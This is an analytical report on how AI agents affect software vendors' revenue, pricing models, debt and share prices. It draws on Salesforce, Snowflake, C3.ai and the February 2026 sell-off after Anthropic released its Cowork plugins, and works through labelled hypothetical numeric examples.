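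Vendors seldom publish any of those numbers. Outsiders mostly see three company-wide figures, where the effects appear later: net revenue retention, contracted future revenue and total revenue. Contracted future revenue, or the remaining performance obligation, is what customers have committed to pay for service the vendor hasn't delivered yet. The "current" part covers the next twelve months.

These totals can be far apart. For example, a hypothetical vendor has 1,200 customers who each pay $10,000 a year on one-year contracts, and 100 contracts come up for renewal at the start of every month. From January, each customer that renews cuts a fifth of its seats, and no new customers join.

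| Months since the cuts began | Contracted future revenue | Latest quarter's revenue | Net revenue retention over twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9% | −3% | 99% |
| 6 | −15% | −8% | 97% |
| 12 | −20% | −18% | 89% |

After three months, every customer that could cut has done so, but retention still looks almost perfect because nine of the twelve months it covers came before the cuts. A vendor that compared today's contracts with those of a year ago would report 95%. Unlike the other two columns, though, retention excludes new customers' contracts, so they can't hide the cuts.

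Longer contracts can hide the same cuts. If the customers in this example had renewed for two years instead of one, contracted revenue after three months would be up 35%, and the current part would be down only 2%. An analyst should ask about contract length before treating a rise in contracted revenue as good news.

### What acquisitions and price rises hide

Salesforce's revenue grew 13% in the quarter to October 2026. A year earlier it had grown 9%, according to Salesforce's *FY26 Q3 Financial Results* (2025). In between, Salesforce bought Informatica, whose sales counted as growth for the following year, so the higher rate doesn't by itself show that the existing business sped up.

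The table excludes revenue from acquired companies. The figure for Informatica comes from Salesforce's reports. The figure for Fin and Contentful, two smaller companies whose purchase Salesforce expected to complete in the autumn, is an estimate. In August, Salesforce (2026) said the two would add $200 million in revenue by the end of January, and the estimate is based on the assumption that a third of it arrived by October.

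| Growth on a year earlier | Quarter to July 2026 | Quarter to October 2026 | Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 11% | 13% | 8–10% |
| Informatica | 4.5 points | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Fin and Contentful | – | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Everything else | 6.5% | 8% | 5.5–7.5% |

Informatica adds little to growth in the January quarter because Salesforce already owned it for most of the same quarter a year before. The slowdown in the forecast that disappointed investors in December is therefore smaller than it looks, because acquisitions had raised the 13% growth before it. Without acquisitions, Salesforce has been growing at 6% to 9% a year. That is slow for a software company, but growth would be much lower if customers were leaving in large numbers.

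Growth in contracted revenue also has to be separated from growth through acquisitions. The current part of Salesforce's contracted revenue grew 14% in the year to October 2026, to $33.6 billion, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's filing. Wheatley reported that Salesforce expects this growth to slow to 9% by the end of January. But when Salesforce bought Informatica, it forecast growth of about 11% without the acquisition and about 15% with it, according to Alpha Spread. If Informatica was still adding about four points in October, the underlying rate was about 10%, and the expected 9% is only slightly lower.

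The revenue due after more than a year is less reassuring. Subtracting the current part from the total gives $30.1 billion in October 2025 and $31.7 billion in October 2026, a rise of only 5% even with Informatica included. Salesforce's move to longer contracts should have raised this part most. The change may be too recent to have had much effect. Customers may also be committing to smaller amounts, which we can't rule out from the totals.

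Earnings per share can mislead too. Salesforce's rose 13% in the October quarter although its net income fell 2.5%, because the company had spent $25 billion buying back shares and had 14% fewer outstanding. Operating profit rose by roughly a fifth, so net income fell because of items further down the accounts, such as interest, tax or investments.

Cash flow should be another early sign when customers pay a year in advance, because the cash from a smaller renewal arrives before the revenue does. But a single quarter is too noisy. Xinhua reported that Salesforce's free cash flow fell 33% in the October quarter, but it had risen 81% in the quarter before. Over the two quarters together it fell about 8%. The forecast for the year is steadier evidence. Salesforce began the year expecting operating cash flow to grow by 9% to 10%, and by August it expected 4% to 5%. Lost renewals could explain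 the lower forecast, but so could the cost of the acquisitions or of any borrowing.

Price rises also hide lost seats, and they make further losses more likely. Suppose a vendor raises its price by 10% a year while its customers cut 5% of their seats a year. Revenue grows 4.5% a year, which satisfies investors, but after three years the vendor has 14% fewer seats at a price 33% higher. In the build-or-buy example earlier, a customer paying $30 a seat each month could save money by building its own tool if it had at least 36 seats. At the new price the threshold is 27 seats, so more customers would be better off leaving.

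### Why agents threaten pricing by the seat

A company can depend on a program as much as ever and still need fewer seats, for example when AI handles a support team's easy calls. The vendor still stores and protects the data, and it may have more work to do, since an AI agent can read in a minute what an employee would read in a week. A vendor that charges per seat then earns less, even though its costs may rise.

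Benioff told analysts in December that Salesforce's seats were "durable", according to Wheatley. He could be right for sales teams, if companies use agents to sell more with the same people. A vendor could support this claim by publishing changes in its seat count alongside changes in its customers' headcount. If customers employ 10% fewer people and rent 10% fewer seats, the vendor is losing income to layoffs. If they rent 25% fewer seats, some of the remaining staff are giving up the program as well.

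Vendors usually respond by selling agents themselves and charging for what the agents do. This can keep revenue growing while the business gets worse. In another invented example, a customer rents 1,000 seats at $100 each a month. It then cuts 30% of the seats and buys 200,000 agent tasks a year from the same vendor at $2 each. The vendor earns a gross margin of 80% on seats and spends $1 on computing for each task.

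| Per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from seats | $1,200,000 | $840,000 |
| Revenue from agent tasks | – | $400,000 |
| Total revenue | $1,200,000 | $1,240,000 |
| Gross profit from seats | $960,000 | $672,000 |
| Gross profit from agent tasks | – | $200,000 |
| Total gross profit | $960,000 | $872,000 |
| Gross margin | 80% | 70% |

Net revenue retention for this customer is 103%, so an investor who looks only at revenue would think the vendor had made the change successfully. But the vendor has $88,000 less to pay its programmers and salespeople. If paying them costs $800,000 a year for a customer of this size, the vendor's profit on the account falls by 55%, from $160,000 to $72,000.

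The vendor lost $960 of gross profit with each seat, so it would have to sell 960 tasks to make up for each one, or 288,000 in all. The customer would then be paying 18% more than it did at the start, which it may not accept. Alternatively, the vendor could recover its old gross profit if the cost of a task fell from $1 to 56 cents. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen fast enough to make that plausible. But the customer can see AI price lists too, and it will probably ask for cheaper tasks at the next renewal.

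Sales of agents are still small compared with sales of seats. In August 2026 Salesforce said that Agentforce, its line of agents, was bringing in more than $1.5 billion a year, up over 240%. That is about 3.5% of its subscription revenue, so an equal loss elsewhere would cancel it out. The growth rate needs checking because the company included Slackbot and other AI products in the Agentforce figure starting with the quarter that ended in July.

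### Pricing by seat, by usage and by outcome

Under usage pricing, the customer pays for each task, query or unit of computing. Under outcome pricing, it pays only when the software achieves something agreed, such as settling a customer's complaint. The choice determines who loses money when things go wrong:

| Pricing | What the vendor risks | What the customer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Customers employing fewer people, and heavy users who cost more than they pay | Paying for seats that nobody uses |
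| Usage | Customers having less work, or sending it to a cheaper rival | Unpredictable bills, and paying for failed attempts |
| Outcome | Paying for the computing behind failed attempts | Paying for results it would have got anyway, and disputes over what counts |

Suppose the agent in the example succeeds in only 70% of its 200,000 tasks. Under usage pricing, the vendor still receives $400,000 and keeps $200,000 after computing costs, while the customer pays $2.86 per successful task. Under outcome pricing at $2 per successful task, the vendor receives $280,000 and keeps $80,000, and it would keep nothing if half the tasks failed.

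Under usage pricing, a vendor earns more when its agent needs two attempts. Outcome pricing removes that incentive, but a vendor can only offer it safely if its agent is reliable and both sides can agree on when a job is done. Customer support comes closest to meeting these conditions, while an outcome contract for "better marketing" would be much harder to write. Salesforce agreed in June to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion, and Salesforce (2026) described Fin's agent by the share of customers' queries it resolves, which is the kind of number needed to set an outcome price.

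Few vendors have settled on one way to charge. Salesforce sells agents through company-wide licences and seat-based packages, according to Futurum Group's *Salesforce Q3 FY 2026*. ERP Today's *Salesforce Lifts Guidance as Informatica Acquisition, AI Momentum Strengthen Growth Outlook* describes a shift towards charging for consumption. Bookings of Salesforce's premium packages, which add agents to the ordinary sales and service programs, more than doubled in the quarter to July 2026. Such packages protect revenue from seats for a while by raising the price of each seat, but the vendor again bears the risk that some customers will use the agents heavily.

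### A vendor that charges by usage

Snowflake, which stores companies' data, has charged for usage all along, billing customers mainly for the computing they use to analyse that data. Its income therefore rises when AI agents run more queries, however many people the customer employs. Its revenue grew 43% to $1.74 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Snowflake's shares surge as strong revenue growth and guidance outweigh earnings miss* (Wheatley, 2026).

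| Quarter to | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 33% | 35% | 43% |
| Net revenue retention | 126% | 126% | 129% |
| Growth in contracted future revenue | 38% | 30% | 21% |

The April figures come from Snowflake (2026) and the July ones from Pulse 2.0's *Snowflake*.

That growth came with a lower gross margin. 金融界's *Snowflake(SNOW.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the company's call with analysts, reports that the adjusted margin on product revenue fell from 76% to 72.6% in a year, and that managers attributed the fall to AI work, which earns a lower margin than ordinary computing. Product revenue rose by about $524 million and gross profit on it by about $342 million, so the margin on the added revenue was lower still, at about 65%. Snowflake has lowered its forecast for the year's margin to 73.5%, according to EconoTimes' *Snowflake Raises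 Fiscal 2027 Product-Revenue Guidance to $6.232 Billion* (2026).

Snowflake still raised its forecast for operating profit, largely because it hired less. It added 353 staff in the first nine months of its financial year, compared with about 1,200 in the same period a year earlier. Slower hiring helps offset a falling margin for a year or two, but not indefinitely. Snowflake's managers also hope to negotiate lower prices with AI companies and to run open models on the company's own chips.

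The slowdown in contracted revenue is harder to interpret. One new contract, the largest three-year deal in Snowflake's history, is worth $100 million a year. If all $300 million was new business, it accounted for almost four of the 21 percentage points of growth. Customers may be less willing to make multi-year commitments while AI prices are changing so fast. Or they may be using up their existing commitments faster than expected, which lowers the remaining balance but is good for Snowflake. Contracted revenue is a much better warning sign for a company that charges per seat than for one that charges for usage.

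Some of Snowflake's growth comes from replacing other vendors' products. Chief executive Sridhar Ramaswamy said that customers mostly pay for CoWork, Snowflake's AI assistant for office staff, from their budgets for the reporting software it replaces. He said Flix, the parent of the bus company FlixBus, had replaced a whole set of subscription tools with it. These examples come from the seller, and he gave no sums. If they are typical, the money is staying in the software industry but moving to the companies that hold the data.

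### C3.ai, and what separates the three

C3.ai's revenue fell 29% from a year earlier in the quarter to October 2026, and it withdrew its forecast, even though it sells AI software to large companies and an AI boom should have helped it. RTTNews' *C3.ai, Inc. Q2 Loss Rises* reports that revenue fell from $75.15 million to about $53 million.

That is almost the same as the $53.3 million C3.ai reported for the quarter to January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *C3 AI shares plunge as earnings miss, shrinking sales and weak outlook* (2026). So most of the 29% fall happened within three months, at the end of 2025, and revenue had barely changed three quarters later. Year-on-year percentages can make a sudden loss look like a continuing decline for a year afterwards. This drop was so sudden that in mid-January, with two weeks of the quarter left, analysts still expected about $76 million.

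*C3.ai revenue seen falling 23% in fiscal 2026 before modest rebound* (Kataria and Kansal, 2026) attributes the decline to customers delaying purchases and taking longer to decide while they reconsidered their AI budgets. Replacement could also explain it, because customers might now build a finished AI application themselves with a coding agent. The difference matters because a customer that delays is probably more likely to come back than one that has built its own tool. C3.ai could help outsiders distinguish the two by reporting how many lost deals ended with the customer building the software, choosing a rival or buying nothing.

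The three companies differ mainly in what an agent needs from them and whether they can charge for it. Agents need the data in Snowflake, and every query costs the customer money. They also need the records in Salesforce, but most of its prices still depend on the number of people using it. They may not need C3.ai's applications. Size and contract terms matter too, since a few postponed deals can ruin a quarter for a company with $53 million of revenue but would barely affect Salesforce's results.

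Three companies are too few to establish this pattern, and none sells the kind of narrow tool that is cheapest to rebuild. Many vendors of such tools are private and publish no accounts, so an analyst has to rely on their customers' renewal records.

### Gartner's estimate of the spending at risk

Gartner, the technology research company, estimated in July 2026 that up to $234 billion of spending on business applications would be exposed to agents by 2030. That is about five times Salesforce's expected revenue for the current year. But the estimate is an upper limit, and the exposed spending won't necessarily be lost.

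In the invented case above, the $360,000 that the customer stopped spending on seats was fully exposed to agents. The vendor replaced it with $400,000 of other revenue, but at a lower margin. If the customer had bought the tasks from a different company, the vendor would have lost the whole $360,000. If an employee had built an agent in-house, most of the money would have left the industry. The total for exposed spending is the same in all three cases, so subtracting it from forecasts of software revenue would be a mistake. It is more useful for finding which kinds of application deserve a closer look.

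### Debt

Investors have often bought software companies with borrowed money, because subscription revenue seemed dependable enough to cover the interest. Debt makes a company much more vulnerable to a modest loss of customers.

An invented vendor has revenue of $100 million, fixed costs of $60 million and costs that vary with sales of $10 million, so its yearly profit is $30 million. Without debt, it could lose a third of its customers before its profit fell to zero. If its owners borrowed $180 million, six times its yearly profit, at 10% interest, the interest would take $18 million a year, and losing about 13% of its customers would eliminate the remaining profit.

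The vendor may run into trouble sooner, when the loan falls due. If it has lost 10% of its customers by then, its profit before interest is $21 million. A lender who will again lend six times profit offers $126 million, so the vendor has to find another $54 million to repay the old loan. If it can't, it will default, even though it has kept 90% of its customers and made every interest payment on time.

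For an indebted vendor, the date of the next large repayment and any agreement to add unpaid interest to the loan therefore matter more than next quarter's growth. Such an agreement can hide a shortage of cash for years. Gross margin matters too, because a vendor that replaces seats with agent tasks, as in the example above, has less left to pay interest even if its revenue is growing.

In the October quarter, Snowflake issued $4.3 billion of convertible notes, which lenders can exchange for shares, and used part of the money to buy back notes due in 2027, its next repayment. It lost $229 million in the quarter but holds $7.6 billion in cash and investments, so its lenders don't depend on its becoming profitable soon.

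Salesforce is spending much more than it brings in. It spent $25 billion on its own shares and agreed to buy Fin, the marketing firm Braze and the customer-service firm Cresta for a total of about $12 billion. Its operating cash flow in its last full financial year was expected to be nearly $15 billion. Unless the sellers accept shares as payment, most of the difference has to come from savings or borrowing. A company of its size can probably afford that, but it will have less room to cut prices if customers bargain harder.

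The most exposed vendors are smaller ones whose owners borrowed when growth looked safe. Many borrowed from private credit funds, which lend directly to companies and don't sell the loans on an open market, so there is no daily price that would reveal trouble. But American funds that file public reports list each loan's face value and their own estimate of what it is worth. When a private software company publishes no accounts, a lender's markdown of its loan from 98% to 80% of face value may be the earliest warning an outsider can get.

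## What falling share prices do and do not show

Investors reprice listed software companies every trading day, sometimes long before anything changes in the companies' accounts, whereas private software loans have no daily price. In February 2026 investors marked down almost the whole listed industry at once, and many people took the fall as evidence that AI was replacing software.

### The February sell-off

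Anthropic launched Cowork, an AI agent for office work, in January 2026, and software shares soon slipped, according to Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026). At the end of the month the company added 11 plug-ins that set up Cowork for jobs such as sales, finance and customer support. One of them, for legal work, reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance.

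Reports differ on when Anthropic released its Cowork plugins. Bloomberg's *‘Get Me Out’* seems to put the release on Tuesday 3 February, the day share prices fell most. Anthropic's announcement, *Customize Cowork with plugins*, is undated, but Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) covered it on Friday 30 January, and Law Gazette gives the same day. Investors therefore had a weekend and a full trading day to think about the release before the sell-off.

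On the Tuesday of the selloff, a group of American software shares tracked by Goldman Sachs fell 6%, according to Reinicke, Easton and Ren's *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*. Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026) reports that Thomson Reuters fell nearly 16% and RELX, which owns the legal database LexisNexis, fell 14%. Salesforce fell about 7%, leaving it down almost 26% since New Year, according to Lee and Salve's *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption* (2026).

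Press reports give very different sizes for the loss, because they count different shares over different periods:

| Loss | Shares counted | Period |
|---|---|---|
| $285 billion | Software, financial services and asset management | 3 February |
| About $830 billion | Software and services companies in the S&P 500 | 28 January to 4 February |
| About $2 trillion | Software companies | Two weeks or a year, depending on the report |

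The $285 billion fall that Reinicke and colleagues reported includes asset managers such as Ares and KKR, whose funds had invested in software companies. Law Gazette attributes the same sum to legal technology companies over five days, probably by mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that the $2 trillion fall took a little over two weeks, while Henriques (2026), in *The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't*, wrote that it took a year. Reuters' figure of $830 billion makes the longer period more plausible.

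Anthropic released the legal plug-in as a research preview and told users that a licensed lawyer should review everything it produced. Investors were probably reacting less to the tool than to the prospect that AI model developers would also start selling finished office software.

### From the April low to December

Shares in the S&P 500's software and services companies fell more than 26% between late January and their low in April, according to *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026). They began to recover in late June, helped by strong results from Salesforce and ServiceNow. By 6 October they were at their highest since November 2025.

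Ehsan (2026) reports in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* that an investment fund holding American software shares rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October but was still slightly below its level of a year earlier. It takes a 35% rise to undo a 26% fall, so a large rebound may only get investors back to where they started.

Ehsan thinks the rebound came mainly from investors paying more for similar profits, and Jose's figures support him. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% to 20.6%, which made expected profits only about 6% higher. If forecasts for the fund's companies rose by as much, investors were paying about a third more for each dollar of 2026 profit. They could stop after one round of weak forecasts.

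AI shares, mostly those of chipmakers, fell sharply in November. هيربرت (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language Financial Times article, links the fall partly to the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections, which made investors fear a political reaction against data centres. The Nasdaq 100 dropped more than 20% from its recent peak. Software shares held up better, and by 26 November both groups were slightly down for the year.

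Share price changes varied widely around the average. The security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike were up 89% and 72% for the year, while Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30% and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, was down 58%. Intuit was already down 40% in mid-February, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), so someone who bought it then as a bargain had lost 30% by late November. Salesforce's shares fell again in December, after the forecast that disappointed investors.

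### How a share price can fall while revenue grows

A company is worth the cash it will produce in future, with distant cash counting for less. The discount rate is the yearly return investors want for waiting and taking the risk. If cash flow grows at the same rate for ever, the sum simplifies to

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate).

Suppose a company will produce $100 million next year and the discount rate is 10%. If investors expect growth of 5% a year, the company is worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.05), or $2 billion. If they come to expect 2%, it is worth $100 million ÷ (0.10 − 0.02), or $1.25 billion, which is 37.5% less.

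The accounts would barely show the difference at first. The company still produces $100 million next year, then $102 million instead of $105 million the year after. Its revenue can keep growing. The price falls so far because 63% of the original $2 billion came from cash expected more than ten years away. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) uses the same formula for OpenAI and Anthropic, and in its main case about three quarters of their value comes from after the tenth year.

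A price is therefore a guess about the 2030s and beyond, and it doesn't reveal what the guess is. A 26% fall, as in the software index, would take the $2 billion company to about $1.5 billion. Any of these changes would be enough:

- Investors expect growth of 3.2% a year instead of 5%.
- They see a 69% chance that growth will drop to 2%.
- They see a 26% chance that the company will become worthless.
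- They expect the same growth but want a return of 11.8% instead of 10%.

A higher discount rate may be unrelated to AI, or AI may be the cause. Thomas Shipp of the brokerage LPL Financial told Bloomberg that the range of possible growth rates for software companies had widened, and investors usually want a higher return when they are less sure of the outcome.

Debt magnifies the fall in share price. If the company is worth $2 billion and owes $800 million, its shares are worth $1.2 billion. When the company's value drops to $1.25 billion, its shares are worth $450 million. A 37.5% fall in the company's value therefore cuts the value of its shares by 62.5%.

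### Testing whether AI caused a fall

An event study compares a share's return around an event with the return it would normally have had. The analyst first uses earlier months to estimate how the share moves with the market:

expected return = a + b × market return.

A share's abnormal return is its actual return minus its expected return. On 3 February the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.6%. Suppose a software share usually moves 1.25% for every 1% move in the index and otherwise has no trend. Its expected return that day was −2%, so if it fell 6%, its abnormal return was −4%. If its abnormal returns typically vary by 2% a day, a fall of that size is unusual but not extraordinary. Fifty software shares falling together wouldn't be fifty independent pieces of evidence, because one item of news can move them all.

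The result depends heavily on which days are measured. Many event studies use a window of three trading days, from the day before the event to the day after. Around the true release date, 30 January, that window runs from Thursday to Monday, so it misses the Tuesday sell-off but includes the Thursday, when Microsoft fell 10% because investors were worried about slowing cloud sales. A longer window would include the Tuesday, but also more unrelated news.

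On Monday evening, before the Tuesday fall, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told analysts that AI had become so good at writing and managing business software that many vendors might become irrelevant. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The tech stock free fall doesn't make any sense*, links the sell-off to that remark. An event study can't separate the effect of this remark from that of the plug-ins, though both would count as fear of AI. Where whole event windows overlap, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a study of how AI releases move American government bond yields, uses a regression that allows one day's return to reflect several releases.

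Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal information, fell 14% to 16%, while Goldman's group of software stocks fell 6%. Comparing these falls suggests an effect of about 8 to 10 points specific to legal information, on top of a general fear about software. However, a Canadian bank had also cut its target price for Thomson Reuters from C$300 to C$190 that week, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*.

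Shares in the London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data, fell 13%. *AI software sell-off*, from interactive investor, treats the fall as a sign of panic because the company's business didn't overlap with Anthropic's product. That is true of the legal plug-in, but Anthropic released finance and data plug-ins on the same day.

Published event studies address related questions but don't answer this one. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines Anthropic's announcements between January and March 2026. Its sample includes eight companies that service older computer systems, 16 financial companies that depend on such systems, and a comparison group of seven software or infrastructure companies. Around 24 February, trading roughly doubled in both the service companies and the comparison group, which suggests that the news affected the comparison group too. The service companies'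 abnormal returns were close to zero, and the financial companies did worse. On 24 February, Anthropic released plug-ins it had developed with partners such as the data company FactSet, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Links AI Agent With Tools for Investment Banking, HR* (2026), so investors may have seen some vendors as Anthropic's partners rather than as companies it would harm. With so few companies in the sample, the results are only suggestive.

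Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied 29 releases of leading AI models. They sorted companies by how closely their shares had moved with growth in AI use, measured from 380 trillion tokens of paid requests. In the five days around a release, shares in the most exposed companies returned 1.7% more than shares in the least exposed, or 0.9% more after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The smaller figure is significant only at the 10% level. Releases do seem to change investors' views of who gains and who loses, but the study doesn't single out software companies.

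Borri and colleagues also found that the gap averaged 0.60% a week overall and still averaged 0.34% a week when they left out the release weeks. An event study limited to release dates would miss that gradual part. Legal information shares may be an example, since Law Gazette cites an analyst who found that their prices had peaked before July 2025.

### Other causes of the fall

The software index was already about 15% below its October peak when its losing streak began on 28 January, two days before the plug-ins came out. Thomson Reuters had lost nearly half its value in a year. Fear of AI may explain some of these earlier falls, but investors also had other reasons to sell.

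Higher interest rates raise the discount rate. One extra percentage point would take 17% off the value of the company growing at 5% and 11% off the one growing at 2%, so faster-growing companies lose more. But other companies' share prices would fall too. According to Struta (2026), a software index fell more than 20% between the start of the year and 6 February while the S&P 500 was flat, so interest rates can't be the main explanation for that fall.

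Very high share prices also fall more sharply when investors expect slightly less growth. Whalesbook's *AI Fear Sparks Software Sell-Off, Valuations Hit Historic Lows* reports that a group of software shares fell from more than 100 times expected earnings in late 2021 to 21 times. In the simple constant-growth formula with a 10% discount rate, a price of 100 times next year's cash flow requires 9% growth a year for ever. If investors then expect 8%, the price halves.

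Growth in the industry had slowed from about 30% a year in 2021 and 2022, and Struta reports that it levelled off after a low in early 2025. Investors had known about the slowdown for years, so it can't explain a sudden fall in one week, but it may have made them more inclined to believe the worst. Recent results were also relatively weak. By early February, 71% of software companies in the S&P 500 had beaten revenue forecasts, compared with 85% of technology companies overall.

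The Bank for International Settlements' *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) adds that investors had been moving out of large American growth companies since late 2025. War in the Middle East unsettled markets again in March. Dubach's *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (2026) also points to funds that automatically sell whole groups of shares. But prices should recover soon after forced selling ends, and software shares kept falling until April.

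### Foresight or overreaction

Falling share prices may show that investors foresaw real damage. Company accounts are weak evidence against this, because losses show up there late and one good quarter can't refute a fear about growth in the 2030s. Chegg's shares roughly halved in 2023, before most of its revenue disappeared. Intuit's shares kept falling, which also suggests that some of the investors who sold in February were right about particular companies.

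The other reading is that investors priced all software alike. Paul Wick of the fund manager Seligman told Struta that there was no real sign of large companies replacing big vendors with software they had built themselves. A manager at Baillie Gifford complained in Portfolio Adviser's *Baillie Gifford’s James* that the market was treating companies with very different economics as equally risky. Dubach, like Klotz, expects companies to keep their core record systems, and thinks the tools in danger are those whose main value is a convenient interface. The later split between security companies and Intuit fits this view. Many of the people making this argument own or recommend software shares, but the sellers had interests too, since hedge funds had by Dubach's count made $24 billion by betting against the sector.

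Selling all vendors alike isn't necessarily a mistake, however. Suppose each of 100 vendors is worth $2 billion if AI doesn't replace its product and $0.5 billion if it does. Investors learn that 30 will be replaced but not which ones. Each vendor is then worth 0.7 × $2 billion + 0.3 × $0.5 billion = $1.55 billion, so all 100 fall by 22.5%, including the 70 that won't be replaced. When investors learn which vendors will be replaced, 70 rise back to $2 billion and 30 fall to $0.5 billion, but the total stays at $155 billion. Investors would have overreacted only if they had priced the whole group below that total.

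The rebound is some evidence that the sell-off was excessive. The software fund rose 41% from 13 April, compared with 21% for a fund that follows the Nasdaq 100. But starting from 13 April makes the recovery look stronger, and good news that nobody could have predicted in February would produce the same rise even if the sell-off had been justified. Investors are also still worried. If software profits grow by about 20% in 2026 while share prices end up roughly flat, investors will be paying about 17% less for each dollar of profit than they did in January. Some of that drop reflects the wider fall in technology shares.

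Loan performance is another check, because slower growth hurts shareholders, but lenders lose money only if a borrower can't repay. In March, BIS found that listed funds that lend heavily to software companies had performed about 5 percentage points worse since October 2025 than those that lend little. By July, BIS's *AI disruption in private credit* (2026) reported that AI had not yet affected the software loans and that neither the funds nor their shareholders were pricing those loans differently. Healthy loans and depressed share prices are more consistent with slower growth than with mass failure. But the borrowers are mostly private companies, so they are only loosely comparable to Salesforce or Intuit.

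### Whether the two fears contradict each other

In February, software stocks fell, the chipmaker AMD lost 17%, and Alphabet fell after it projected $185 billion of spending on AI (Romero, 2026, *The Stock Market Has No Idea What's Coming*). Investors seemed to fear both that AI would destroy software and that the money spent on AI would be wasted. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, said that "both outcomes cannot occur at once," arguing that if AI is good enough to replace software, the spending will pay off.

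The argument fails, first because share prices reflect the chances of different outcomes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI ruins software, a 40% chance that the AI spending is wasted and a 20% chance of neither. As Arya says, the two disasters never happen together. If a software share and an AI share are each worth $40 after their own disaster and $100 otherwise, both are worth $76 today. So both can fall 24% at once without contradiction. Lichtenberg made a similar reply to Arya in the same article.

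The two disasters can also happen together, because companies that build a useful technology may not profit from it. In the earlier build-or-buy example, the customer stopped paying $54,000 for a subscription and paid $500 in model charges to write its own tool. The software vendor lost all of that revenue, and the AI company gained less than 1% of it. The AI company would earn more if its agents also maintained the tool, but competition between similar models pushes prices down.

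The revenue AI companies need is also much larger than the revenue software vendors can afford to lose. Peterson calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion in ten years' time to justify what investors paid in the spring of 2026, or $733 billion on more generous assumptions. Dubach cites a Gartner forecast of $1.43 trillion for all software spending in 2026. If that grew 7% a year, it would reach about $2.8 trillion in ten years. Losing a tenth of it to AI companies would ruin many vendors, but the AI companies would still fall far short of either target without other income.

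Arya's claim is stronger for chipmakers, the companies he was discussing. They earn money when AI companies build data centres, so heavy use of AI should support their sales even if the AI companies earn little from it, at least while investors keep funding them. Yet on 20 February Fortune reported that his own bank, Bank of America, was warning both that AI would eat into existing businesses and that AI spending was showing signs of weakness.
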